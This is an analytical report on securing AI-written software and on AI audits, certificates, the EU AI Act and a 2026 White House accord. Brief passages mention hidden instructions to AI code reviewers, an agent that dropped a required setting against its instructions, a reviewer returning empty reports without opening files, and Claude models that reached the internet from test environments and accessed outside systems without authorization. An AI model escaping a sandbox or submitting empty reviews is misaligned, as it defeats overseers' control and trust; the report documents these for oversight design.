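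The cheapest measure is to ask for secure code in the prompt. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, wrote specifications for 100 web applications and gave them to two coding agents, AI systems that write files, install libraries and fix errors until a program runs. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each built every application twice, once from the plain specification and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, such as validating user input and hashing passwords. Andročec then ran the same scanners on all 400 applications:

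| Measure | Plain prompt | With security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Findings per application, Codex | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| Libraries per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Libraries per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code, total | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity warnings about libraries, total | 198 | 344 |

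Adding the paragraph to the prompt reduced findings by 35 percent after statistical adjustment. But it also led the agents to install about twice as many libraries, some of them unnecessary. They often added login software to applications that had no user accounts. A release gate that counted all high-severity findings would have favored the plain prompt, which produced 301 compared with 398 with the paragraph, even though the code the agents wrote themselves was better with the paragraph.

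The extra library warnings came from only three packages. The 67 applications that used at least one package of this kind averaged 5.1 high-severity library warnings, while the 12 that used alternatives had none. Naming the preferred libraries in the prompt might therefore remove most of the problem, but the agents chose the libraries themselves and 12 applications is a small sample. Andročec also counted scanner findings without confirming that anyone could exploit them.

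*Broken by Default* (2026) found a much smaller benefit with older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 50 tasks, security instructions reduced the average share of vulnerable programs from 64.8 to 60.8 percent. The models' age may explain part of the difference, but the type of flaw probably explains more. Much of the improvement in Andročec's experiment was in settings such as security headers, which an agent can configure the same way in every application. In *Broken by Default*, the instructions made almost no difference to memory allocation errors.

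Existing code can affect the security of what a coding agent writes more than the prompt does. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once existed, and asked agents to rewrite it. They gave agents the same task in two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere was secure and one where it was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91 percent of the time in the secure projects but only 42 percent in the insecure ones. Across five models, the average gap was 35.4 percentage points.

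A general reminder to follow security best practices raised GPT-5.6 Sol's results to 100 and 68 percent, but secure surrounding code helped more. Surrounding code had a much smaller effect when agents built a separate web application next to unrelated ones. In that case, insecure neighboring applications reduced the share of correct and secure programs by an average of 3.4 percentage points. A company that plans to use agents on an old codebase should fix known flaws first, because the agents may copy them into new code.

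A scanner can also run while the model writes code. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran one after each new line. When the scanner raised an alert, their system deleted the flagged code and gave the alert to the model before it continued. On 73 Python tasks that tend to produce flaws scanners can detect, this raised the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5 to 64.4 percent.

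The scanners were much less useful on other tasks. On a second benchmark, they flagged at most 5.6 percent of the programs that worked but were insecure. On a third, the most common alert was about a network setting that the task required. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions in the prompt to put the task first.

Lunghi and colleagues also found that clean scans overstated the benefit of giving the model guidance from scanners. On the first set of tasks, this guidance significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but a separate security assessment confirmed a significant gain in only two. A team that uses the same scanner to guide the model and to approve the release is partly measuring how well the model learned to avoid that scanner's alerts. A different scanner or a set of test attacks would be a better release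 check.

### How much AI reviewers catch

AI systems can also review code after they write it. Sun and colleagues took code in which an agent had introduced the known flaw and asked the same agent whether the code contained any bugs. The agents identified the flaw in about 70 percent of cases. Without being asked, they rarely mentioned it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 11.8 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These results are a good reason to make review a separate, compulsory step in the pipeline. But every program in the test was vulnerable, so the test did not measure false alarms.

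A harder test comes from Airbnb. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, collected real vulnerabilities that the company had confirmed and fixed. They gave AI reviewers the pull requests that had introduced 40 of them, without revealing that anything was wrong. In a second test, the reviewers searched existing code for 49 vulnerabilities:

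| Model | Found in the pull request | Found in existing code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

The best reviewer would have let 19 of the 40 vulnerable changes through, and 17 after a round of improvements to its prompt. The samples are small, and GPT-5.5 also judged whether each model had found the vulnerability, which may have favored its own reviews. Both companies have since released stronger models. The test did not count false alarms, so a buyer can't tell how much unnecessary work the reviewers would create.

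Opus 4.7 returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 pull requests without opening any files, mostly when the change was small. A pipeline could easily reject such a review, just as it should reject a security test that never ran. The results also support searching existing code regularly as well as reviewing each change, though the two tests used different instructions.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection, but it concedes two security problems. Similar models may have the same blind spots, so an agent may approve the kind of flaw that it tends to write. An attacker could also hide instructions to the reviewer in the code. For the first problem, the paper proposes using a model specialized in cybersecurity for the final approval. That may help with blind spots, but the specialized model would still read any hidden instructions. For critical changes,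 the Pentagon's requirement of human approval is safer, provided that the person has time to read the code.

### Ignored alerts, routine waivers and overloaded reviewers

Automated alerts often go unanswered. *DEPTEX* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers accepted only about 32 percent of automated pull requests to fix problems in software libraries. Some of the others may have been unnecessary, but developers also have a reason to stop reading alerts when tools treat a flaw in an offline script as urgently as one in a public service. A release gate forces developers to respond, but if most of its alerts are false, they may respond with a waiver.

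A security lead can investigate two waiver requests a month, but will probably sign most of them if 30 arrive every day. Companies seldom publish how many requests they receive, so it is hard to know how common this is, but each company can count its own. If teams waive the same rule every week, either the rule is wrong or they are ignoring a real problem. Expiry dates help only if renewal is harder than the first approval, for example if a more senior manager has to sign. The setting that makes a pipeline ignore failed checks is worse than any of these waivers because it has no signature, reason or end date.

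Human review suffers most from the volume of AI-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that announced in June 2025 that it aimed to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. Ten months later, the company had nearly met its target, and each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment.

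The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did later fixes. This is some evidence that quality did not suffer. But developers usually reverse a change because something has stopped working, and a security flaw may cause no visible problem until someone exploits it.

Other figures suggest that many AI-written changes get no review at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61 percent of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents had no recorded review, 23 percent were reviewed only by agents, and 16 percent showed any human participation. Some developers may have read the code without leaving a comment, but that would leave no record for a buyer who asks for evidence of review.

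AI has not clearly relieved the pressure on code reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, found no support for the claim that using AI for review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up. The interviews suggest that overloaded reviewers turn to AI, so those who use it may have started with more work than their colleagues.

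When reviewers are short of time, requiring human approval only for critical changes is more realistic than requiring it for every change. The developer who wants to release a change should not decide whether it is critical. The pipeline can decide based on which part of the system the change affects, sending any edit to the login code, user permissions, file uploads or the chatbot's instructions to a security engineer. It can also refuse new AI-written changes while more than 20 are waiting for review. This delays the team generating the code, giving it a reason to submit less code or provide more reviewers.

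## Audits and certificates

PermitBot's pipeline records every check it runs, but the records belong to the company that wants to release the chatbot. A city that buys PermitBot may want an outside opinion, which an audit provides. An auditor examines the company's evidence once and produces a report or certificate that every customer can use. The customers depend on the auditor's work but often know little about how thorough it was.

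### The steps of an audit

Take one control from the pipeline: a colleague must approve every change to PermitBot before release. An audit of that control would run roughly as follows:

1. **Scope:** The company and the auditor agree on the systems and dates to cover, here PermitBot in 2026. If they leave out the outside provider that hosts the model, the report contains no evidence about that provider.
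2. **Criteria:** They settle what the auditor will compare the facts with, such as a published standard or the company's own rule. A company could hardly fail a criterion like "changes receive appropriate review".
3. **Evidence:** The auditor reads the rule, interviews developers and obtains a list of the year's 3,000 changes. The auditor should also compare the list with the code now running, in case the list is incomplete.
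4. **Sampling:** The auditor picks 25 changes at random and looks for the approval of each one.
5. **Findings:** One change has no approval, because a developer released it during an outage. The auditor has to decide whether this was an isolated lapse or a sign that the control doesn't work.
6. **Correction:** The company reviews the unapproved change and closes the path that let it through. Adding the missing signature afterward would fix the record but leave the path open.
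7. **Report:** The auditor describes the scope, the tests, the failure and the conclusion.

A control can be badly designed, or people can fail to follow it, and an audit may detect only one of these faults. Suppose PermitBot's approval rule lets developers approve their own changes from a second account. Even if everyone followed the rule all year, one dishonest developer could release anything. Now suppose the rule is sound, but somebody switched it off for two weeks in August to meet a deadline. An auditor who inspects the settings in December will see a well-designed control and no sign of the gap. To find it, the auditor would need evidence from the whole period, including the August change log.

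The design of an AI control is often harder to judge than its operation. An auditor can confirm from logs that a prompt injection filter examined every uploaded document for a year, and may conclude from this that the filter "operated effectively". But the logs don't show whether it would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

### How much a sample can miss

As with injection tests, the chance that a random sample misses every failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the control's failure rate and n is the sample size. If a control fails 5 percent of the time and the auditor samples 25 cases, that chance is 0.95²⁵, or about 28 percent. At that failure rate, 150 of PermitBot's 3,000 changes would have gone out without approval, and auditors would find none of them in more than one audit in four.

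| True failure rate | Sample of 25 misses every failure | Sample of 40 | Sample of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 67% | 55% |
| 5% | 28% | 13% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 1% | 0.2% |

Auditors commonly test about 25 cases of a control that operates every day, although the sample size is usually a matter of judgment. If they find no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 11 percent, so the sample is good evidence that the control does not fail constantly but poor evidence that it does not fail occasionally. If they find one failure, the bound rises to about 18 percent, so an auditor who dismisses a single failure as isolated may be too generous. An auditor needs 59 cases to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure when the failure rate is 5 percent.

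A sample is more likely to catch failures than the table suggests when there are few cases in total, because it covers a larger share of them. If PermitBot's developers made only 40 changes and two lacked approval, a sample of 25 would miss both only about 13 percent of the time. Repeating the audit also helps: three yearly audits with fresh samples of 25 would all miss a steady 5 percent failure rate only about 2 percent of the time, though by then the control would have been failing for three years.

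Clustered failures are harder to catch. If somebody disabled the approval rule for one week and changes were spread evenly over the year, a sample of 25 would miss that week about 62 percent of the time. An attacker needs only one such week. The calculation also assumes that the auditor chooses the sample. If the company picks the 25 examples, the result is almost no evidence about the other 2,975.

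For controls in a pipeline, the auditor can often avoid sampling. A short program can search all 3,000 changes for a missing approval with no more effort than searching 25, although the list of changes may be incomplete or a record may be false. Being able to check every change is probably the best reason to connect audits to pipelines, but it works only for facts that software can read. A program can confirm that a colleague clicked "approve", but to find out whether the colleague read the code, the auditor still has to choose a few cases and ask.

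### What the main schemes examine

Four schemes are most common when a buyer asks an AI supplier for outside evidence. They differ so much that "certified" or "audited" means little until the buyer knows which scheme the supplier used.

| Scheme | Assessor | Evidence | Duration | Main gap for AI security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | Certification body | Policies, risk assessments, records and interviews | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | Covers how the company manages AI, not whether a model resists attack |
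| **SOC 2** | Licensed accounting firm | The company's description of its system, and tests of its controls | Type 1 covers one date; Type 2 covers a period, often three to 12 months | No criteria specific to AI, and the report may exclude the model's host |
| **FedRAMP** | Independent assessor, then a government official | Tests of controls from NIST's SP 800-53, scans and a penetration test | Continuing, with monthly reports and yearly assessments | No AI controls in the standard baselines |
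| **EU conformity assessment** | For most listed high-risk uses, the provider itself | Technical file and quality management system | Until a substantial modification; outside certificates last at most four or five years | "Appropriate" security, and no duty to comply until December 2027 |

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is the only one of the four written as a certificate for AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines that govern an organization's use or development of AI. An annex lists 38 controls, several of which relate to security, including those on recording where data came from, keeping event logs and managing suppliers. A company can exclude a control if it justifies the decision in a document called a statement of applicability.

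The auditor first reviews the documents and then checks whether the company follows them. For model weights, the auditor would ask whether the company had assessed the risk of theft and taken the measures it decided on. The standard contains no test of whether those measures would stop a competent thief. Many companies combine the certificate with one for ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security, which covers access, encryption and similar controls in more depth. Either certificate may cover only one product or office, so a buyer has to read its scope.

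A SOC 2 report is more detailed and is not strictly a certificate. In it, an accounting firm gives its opinion on controls that the company chose to meet general criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Only the security category of those criteria is compulsory. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. The August gap in PermitBot's approvals could therefore appear in a Type 2 report but not in a Type 1 report from December.

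SOC 2 has no pass mark, so a company whose auditor found exceptions still has a report and may advertise it. The buyer therefore needs the pages that list the tests and their results. A company can also exclude a supplier's controls, which is called the carve-out method. For example, a chatbot company could obtain a clean report that covers its website, staff and own servers but excludes the provider that runs the model and receives every prompt. The report has to disclose the exclusion, and the buyer should then ask for the provider's own report.

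FedRAMP ties the audit most closely to a sale, because US agencies generally need an authorization before they put government data into a cloud service. The baseline for moderately sensitive services has 323 controls. An independent assessor tests them, and a government official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must then scan for vulnerabilities and report every month. In 2025 the program began testing a faster route, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and less on long written descriptions.

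FedRAMP controls protect a hosted model much as they protect a database, and measures such as restricted access, encryption and logging help protect against the theft of its weights. But NIST has not finished the AI overlays for the catalog on which the FedRAMP baselines are based, so an assessor can follow the baselines completely without testing for poisoned data or hidden instructions.

Enforcement powers also vary. A certification body can suspend or withdraw an ISO certificate, but a buyer can act on that only if the contract requires the certificate. A SOC 2 report likewise gives a customer no right to better security. A useful contract term would require a new Type 2 report every year that covers the model's host, and would set a deadline for fixing any exception. An agency can stop using a cloud service that loses its FedRAMP authorization, and a provider that lied to obtain the authorization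 could face a false claims case.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Of the four schemes, only the European one will be a legal condition of selling certain products. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist much the same attacks that Annex H of the EU's model clauses lists, including data poisoning. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the act's requirements.

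For most of the act's high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out this assessment itself. It checks its own quality management system and technical file, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Some biometric systems must be assessed by an outside body, known as a notified body, especially if the provider has not fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in products already covered by EU safety law follows the procedure for that product, which may also involve a notified body. The CE mark on a hiring system is therefore not evidence that an outsider has tested its security.

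A 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the act takes full effect.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose AI models |
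| August 2, 2026 | Transparency rules, and the power of the Commission's AI Office to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2027 | Requirements for most high-risk uses that the act lists |
| August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products under existing EU safety law |

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendment "more cosmetic than real" because it gave Brussels more time without reducing the demands on high-risk systems, which Raposo considers excessive. Because of the delay, a buyer who wants Article 15's security protections before December 2027 has to put them in a contract. After that date, national authorities will be able to demand the technical file, order corrections and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Article 15's requirement for "appropriate" security will still be hard to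 enforce unless a European standard defines the term.

Buyers can also take on these duties by accident. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), an organization assumes a provider's obligations if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it or adapts another system to a high-risk use. A city that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants might have to carry out the conformity assessment, even though the model's developer held most of the evidence.

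### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies audited under ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 or FedRAMP normally choose and pay their auditors. An auditor who charges $30,000 a year and expects to keep a client for six years stands to lose $180,000 by being stricter than the client will tolerate. The company's customers would benefit from a strict audit, but they don't pay the auditor and usually don't meet them.

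The best evidence on how audits change when firms hire their own auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual arrangement, in which plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did.

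For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely than those under the usual arrangement to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

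The random assignment makes this strong evidence that incentives matter. The study doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. A smokestack reading is also easier to repeat than a judgment about whether a company's risk assessment was adequate, so the lesson applies best to the parts of a security audit that somebody else can redo, such as recomputing a model's hashes or rerunning a set of test attacks.

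*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a pattern similar to the one in Gujarat across nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, and also when one of the auditors had visited the factory before. The study was not an experiment, so suppliers who pay for their own audits may differ from the rest in other ways.

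Professional rules provide some protection against auditors favouring the suppliers that pay them. Accreditation bodies observe certification auditors at work, and accounting firms review one another. A large buyer can go further by choosing and paying the assessor, changing assessors every few years and hiring a second one to repeat a few tests. The EU's high-risk model clauses already make the buyer pay for the audit, which costs more but gives the auditor a reason to satisfy the buyer. A small customer can at least ask who introduced the supplier to its auditor and what else the auditor sells to the supplier.

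### Certificates without the work behind them

Some certifiers have issued assurances without doing the checks they promised. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought two such cases, both about ordinary websites rather than AI. In 2010 it alleged that ControlScan had given sites privacy and security seals after little or no verification. In 2014 it alleged that TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, had skipped its promised yearly review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. Visitors to these sites could not have told from a seal whether a review had taken place.

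A larger dispute of the same kind began in 2026 over Delve, an American startup that sells software for preparing audits, but nobody has publicly established the facts. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and of sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without real testing. If that is true, hundreds of companies may be relying on worthless documents. The accuser, who writes as DeepDelver, claims in the post *Delve* to work for a current or former client, and published what the post presents as leaked reports.

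Delve denies the accusations. It told its critics that it doesn't issue audit reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly prefilled evidence consisted of standard templates. In a video on April 3, its founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). They also said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots.

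Delve removed substandard audit firms from its network and offered customers free new audits and penetration tests, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by the Mexican university UDLAP. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. These concessions support the narrower complaint that some auditors were not good enough, but not the accusation of fraud. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver takes the claims seriously because they are specific, but acknowledges that he has not verified them.

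Whatever the truth about Delve, its type of business has a weakness. When one company writes the policy templates, collects the evidence and introduces the auditor, a customer may deal only with people whose income depends on a quick pass. IANS Research warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may face legal exposure. A buyer can reduce the risk by looking up the audit firm and asking the supplier for the raw evidence behind two or three controls. For example, if the report states that the supplier tested its backups in May, the supplier should be able to produce the log of that test.

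### The White House accord on frontier developers

Companies that develop the most advanced models are about to face audits of a different kind. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of them. The controls should cover what models can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and keep models from gaining access to computer systems in unintended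 ways.

That last concern followed real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed test incidents. An auditor could examine a control against this, for example, by choosing 60 recent test runs and checking whether each environment blocked outside connections.

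The September text had no dates, but the companies accepted some deadlines on December 3, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on directors is softer, since the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

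The companies must hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing the criteria. The audited companies will also write those criteria, unless they adopt common ones at the regular meetings the accord calls for. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing an engagement letter and still have no audit report a year later.

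The announced terms also don't specify who qualifies as independent, how much access the auditor gets, or whether anybody outside the company will see the findings, all of which a reader would need to know to judge the result. Each company apparently hires its own auditor, the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat. The administration could improve on it cheaply by having the task force assign auditors from an approved list and publish a summary of each report.

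Nobody can enforce the accord as a contract or a regulation. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls it "nonbinding", and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms similarly. The task force used firmer language when it began work in October. It told the companies to report incidents and warned, without stating a penalty, that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

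The accord may still have some limited legal effect. A company that publicly claimed to have passed an audit that never took place could face a deception case like the one the FTC brought against TRUSTe. An agency could also copy the four layers into a contract.

Government experts could do some of the checking. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the federal government examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, Fortune (2026) reported. Developers don't pay government examiners, which removes one of the main problems with private auditors. However, developers can decline to take part, and an examination before release covers one model at one moment, so it doesn't test whether the company's controls work all year.

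### Security duties in the EU code of practice

European law requires more security from the same kind of developer. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the duty. Developers who don't sign the code must still comply with the act.

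Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer first defines a security goal, which names the attackers that its measures should withstand. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state and insiders. The code then lists measures for reaching the goal, many of them aimed at the theft of weights that have not been released:

- an internal register of every device and location that holds the weights
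- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit
- strict limits on which people and programs can reach them, with monitoring of access
- checks against insiders who might steal the weights or tamper with a model
- regular security reviews and test attacks on the developer's own defenses

An auditor can check compliance with a list like this, for example by searching the company's network for large model files that are missing from the register. A developer may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives. This avoids tying developers to today's methods, but it gives them room to argue about whether their measures meet the objectives. The developer must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days of learning about it.

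The code makes one large exemption from these security measures, for models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing something worse than a free alternative. But as free models improve, the exemption covers more of a developer's older models. It also depends only on capability, although a stolen model may reveal training methods or customers' data.

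| | White House accord | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | The six companies that signed | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market; the code applies to those that sign it |
| **Main security concern** | Models that reach or attack other systems | The same risks, plus the theft of model weights |
| **Criteria** | Minimum standards that the companies are to set by January 31, 2027 | The security goal and listed measures, or another way of meeting the act |
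| **Outside check** | An auditor that the company hires | The AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate the model |
| **Penalty** | None stated | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The AI Office has been able to use these powers only since August 2, 2026. They enforce the duties in the act, so a company that breaks a promise in the code is not automatically breaking the law. It would still have to show by some other means that its security was adequate, and its failure to meet its own security goal would be evidence against it. A company that never signed the code avoids that problem but has to persuade the AI Office that its own method is adequate.

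Of the six companies in the accord, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. The companies that accepted that chapter could most easily give the new American auditors something definite to test by giving them the European list. The auditors could start in January with the register of devices that hold the weights, without waiting for six companies to agree on a standard.

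## Evidence on breaches and vulnerabilities

An auditor can confirm that a developer keeps a register of every device that holds its model weights, but not that the register prevents theft. Finding that out would require comparing companies that must follow AI security guidance with similar companies that don't have to. No published study appears to have done this, so there is no direct evidence on whether making the guidance compulsory reduces incidents.

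Most of the requirements are too new to have produced evidence on breaches or vulnerabilities. GSA's clause has been in force for less than two months, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August. Outcome data are also scarce. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda based on expert ratings, still lists two basic tasks as priorities: writing technical standards for the critical components of AI models, and working out how companies should share information about AI security incidents.

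*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites an IBM report in which incidents involving an organization's own AI models rose from 13 to 21 percent of all breaches in a year. Over the same period, the share of organizations that required IT approval before anyone deployed an AI tool fell from 45 to 38 percent. These figures don't establish that the decline in approval rules caused the rise in incidents. Companies also used more AI, which would increase AI incidents even if each system were as secure as before, and the figures don't show whether the companies that dropped the approval rule were the ones that suffered the breaches.

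The closest evidence therefore comes from ordinary cybersecurity. The studies of certification, mandates and engineering practices below cover office networks, payment cards, hospital records and conventional software. None tests a defense against poisoned training data or prompt injection.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92 percent figure

Cyber Essentials is a British certificate for five basic security controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user access and protection against malware. An organization can complete a self-assessment that a certifier verifies, or choose the "Plus" version, in which an assessor also tests its systems. The government has required the certificate for some contracts since soon after the scheme began in 2014, which makes it a useful precedent for turning security advice into a contract requirement.

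The most quoted evidence for Cyber Essentials is that certified organizations make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W of the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, attributes this figure to the company that provides the scheme's cyber insurance. Organizations with a turnover under £20 million that certify all their operations can get £25,000 of this cover at no extra cost. The figure had appeared two months earlier, in September 2024, in the *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) from IASME, which runs the scheme for the NCSC. An earlier figure, based on claims in 2022, was 80 percent.

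The insurance data are encouraging but fall well short of proof, although the UK's cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said in an October 2024 speech that they "prove" the scheme improves security. Anne W gives neither the number of claims nor the method, and the official descriptions differ. IASME wrote that certified organizations made 92 percent fewer claims, while Anne W and Clark said that they were 92 percent less likely to make one. A count of claims means little without the number of organizations in each group.

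A small number of claims would not be a serious problem by itself. If certified organizations made two claims and an equally large uncertified group made 25, the reduction would be 92 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 68 to 99 percent. Even the low end of that interval would be a large reduction.

The makeup of the two groups matters more. The 80 percent figure comes from comparing certified organizations with uncertified ones that held the same insurance policy, according to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). The uncertified organizations may have bought the policy because they expected trouble, whereas certified organizations could get it as part of a package. Some of the certified organizations that Pye Tait Consulting interviewed already had better insurance elsewhere. They might claim on that insurance after an attack, and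 the insurer behind the 92 percent figure would not know about it.

The government commissioned the evaluation to find out whether the scheme works. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organizations that held or had held a certificate and 516 that never had, and followed up with 33 interviews. The results are positive but mostly concern opinions. For example, 82 percent of users were confident that the controls protect against common threats, and 85 percent believed the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. Companies that have paid for a certificate have some reason to think well of it, and their confidence does not measure how often they are breached.

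When asked what would have happened without the scheme, users thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place anyway. Pye Tait Consulting warns that they may be overconfident, or more inclined toward good security to begin with. If the users are right, the controls could be very effective while the certificate itself changed little.

There is better evidence for the controls. The evaluation cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, in which the five controls mitigated 99 percent of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined and none were mitigated without them. The study shows what the controls can stop when organizations implement them properly, but not how often certified organizations do so or how many attacks use other routes, such as a dishonest employee.

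### Requiring the certificate from suppliers

Clark also said that organizations that require Cyber Essentials from their suppliers "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". This claim matters most for procurement, but the evaluation published the same day offers little support for it. Of 315 users who answered a question about managing supply chain risk through the scheme, 8 percent had noticed a reduction in incidents, 35 percent had not, and 57 percent were unsure.

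This is weak evidence either for or against the requirement. Serious incidents are rare, so a company with ten suppliers might see none for several years whether or not the suppliers held certificates. Many buyers also never learn about their suppliers' smaller incidents. The high share of "unsure" answers suggests that most buyers can't observe the outcome they are trying to improve.

IASME cites a more favorable case, the wealth management company St James's Place, which requires Cyber Essentials Plus from the businesses in its network and has reported an 80 percent fall in incidents. Because the requirement covers the whole network, the fall can't be explained by only careful businesses choosing to certify. But a before-and-after comparison of one company can't separate the certificate's effect from that of everything else that changed, including the extra attention a company gives to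 security when it introduces a mandate.

### How a useless certificate can look effective

Careful firms are more likely than careless ones to seek a certificate, and they would have fewer breaches with or without it. This selection effect can make breach rates much lower among certified firms than uncertified ones even if certification prevents no breaches.

Take a hypothetical group of 1,000 careful firms, each with a 2 percent chance of a breach in a year, and 1,000 careless firms, each with a 6 percent chance. Suppose that 800 of the careful firms and 200 of the careless ones get certified, and that certification has no effect on anyone's risk:

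| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Expected breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Certified** | 800 | 200 | 16 + 12 = 28 | 2.8% |
| **Not certified** | 200 | 800 | 4 + 48 = 52 | 5.2% |

The certified firms have 46 percent fewer breaches, but the certificate doesn't cause the difference. The risk of a breach is 2 percent for careful firms and 6 percent for careless ones, with or without a certificate. An insurer could report the 46 percent figure honestly, and a minister could wrongly conclude from it that the certificate works. Comparing equally careful firms would reveal the mistake, but an insurer usually can't observe how careful firms are, even if it can compare firms of the same size and industry.

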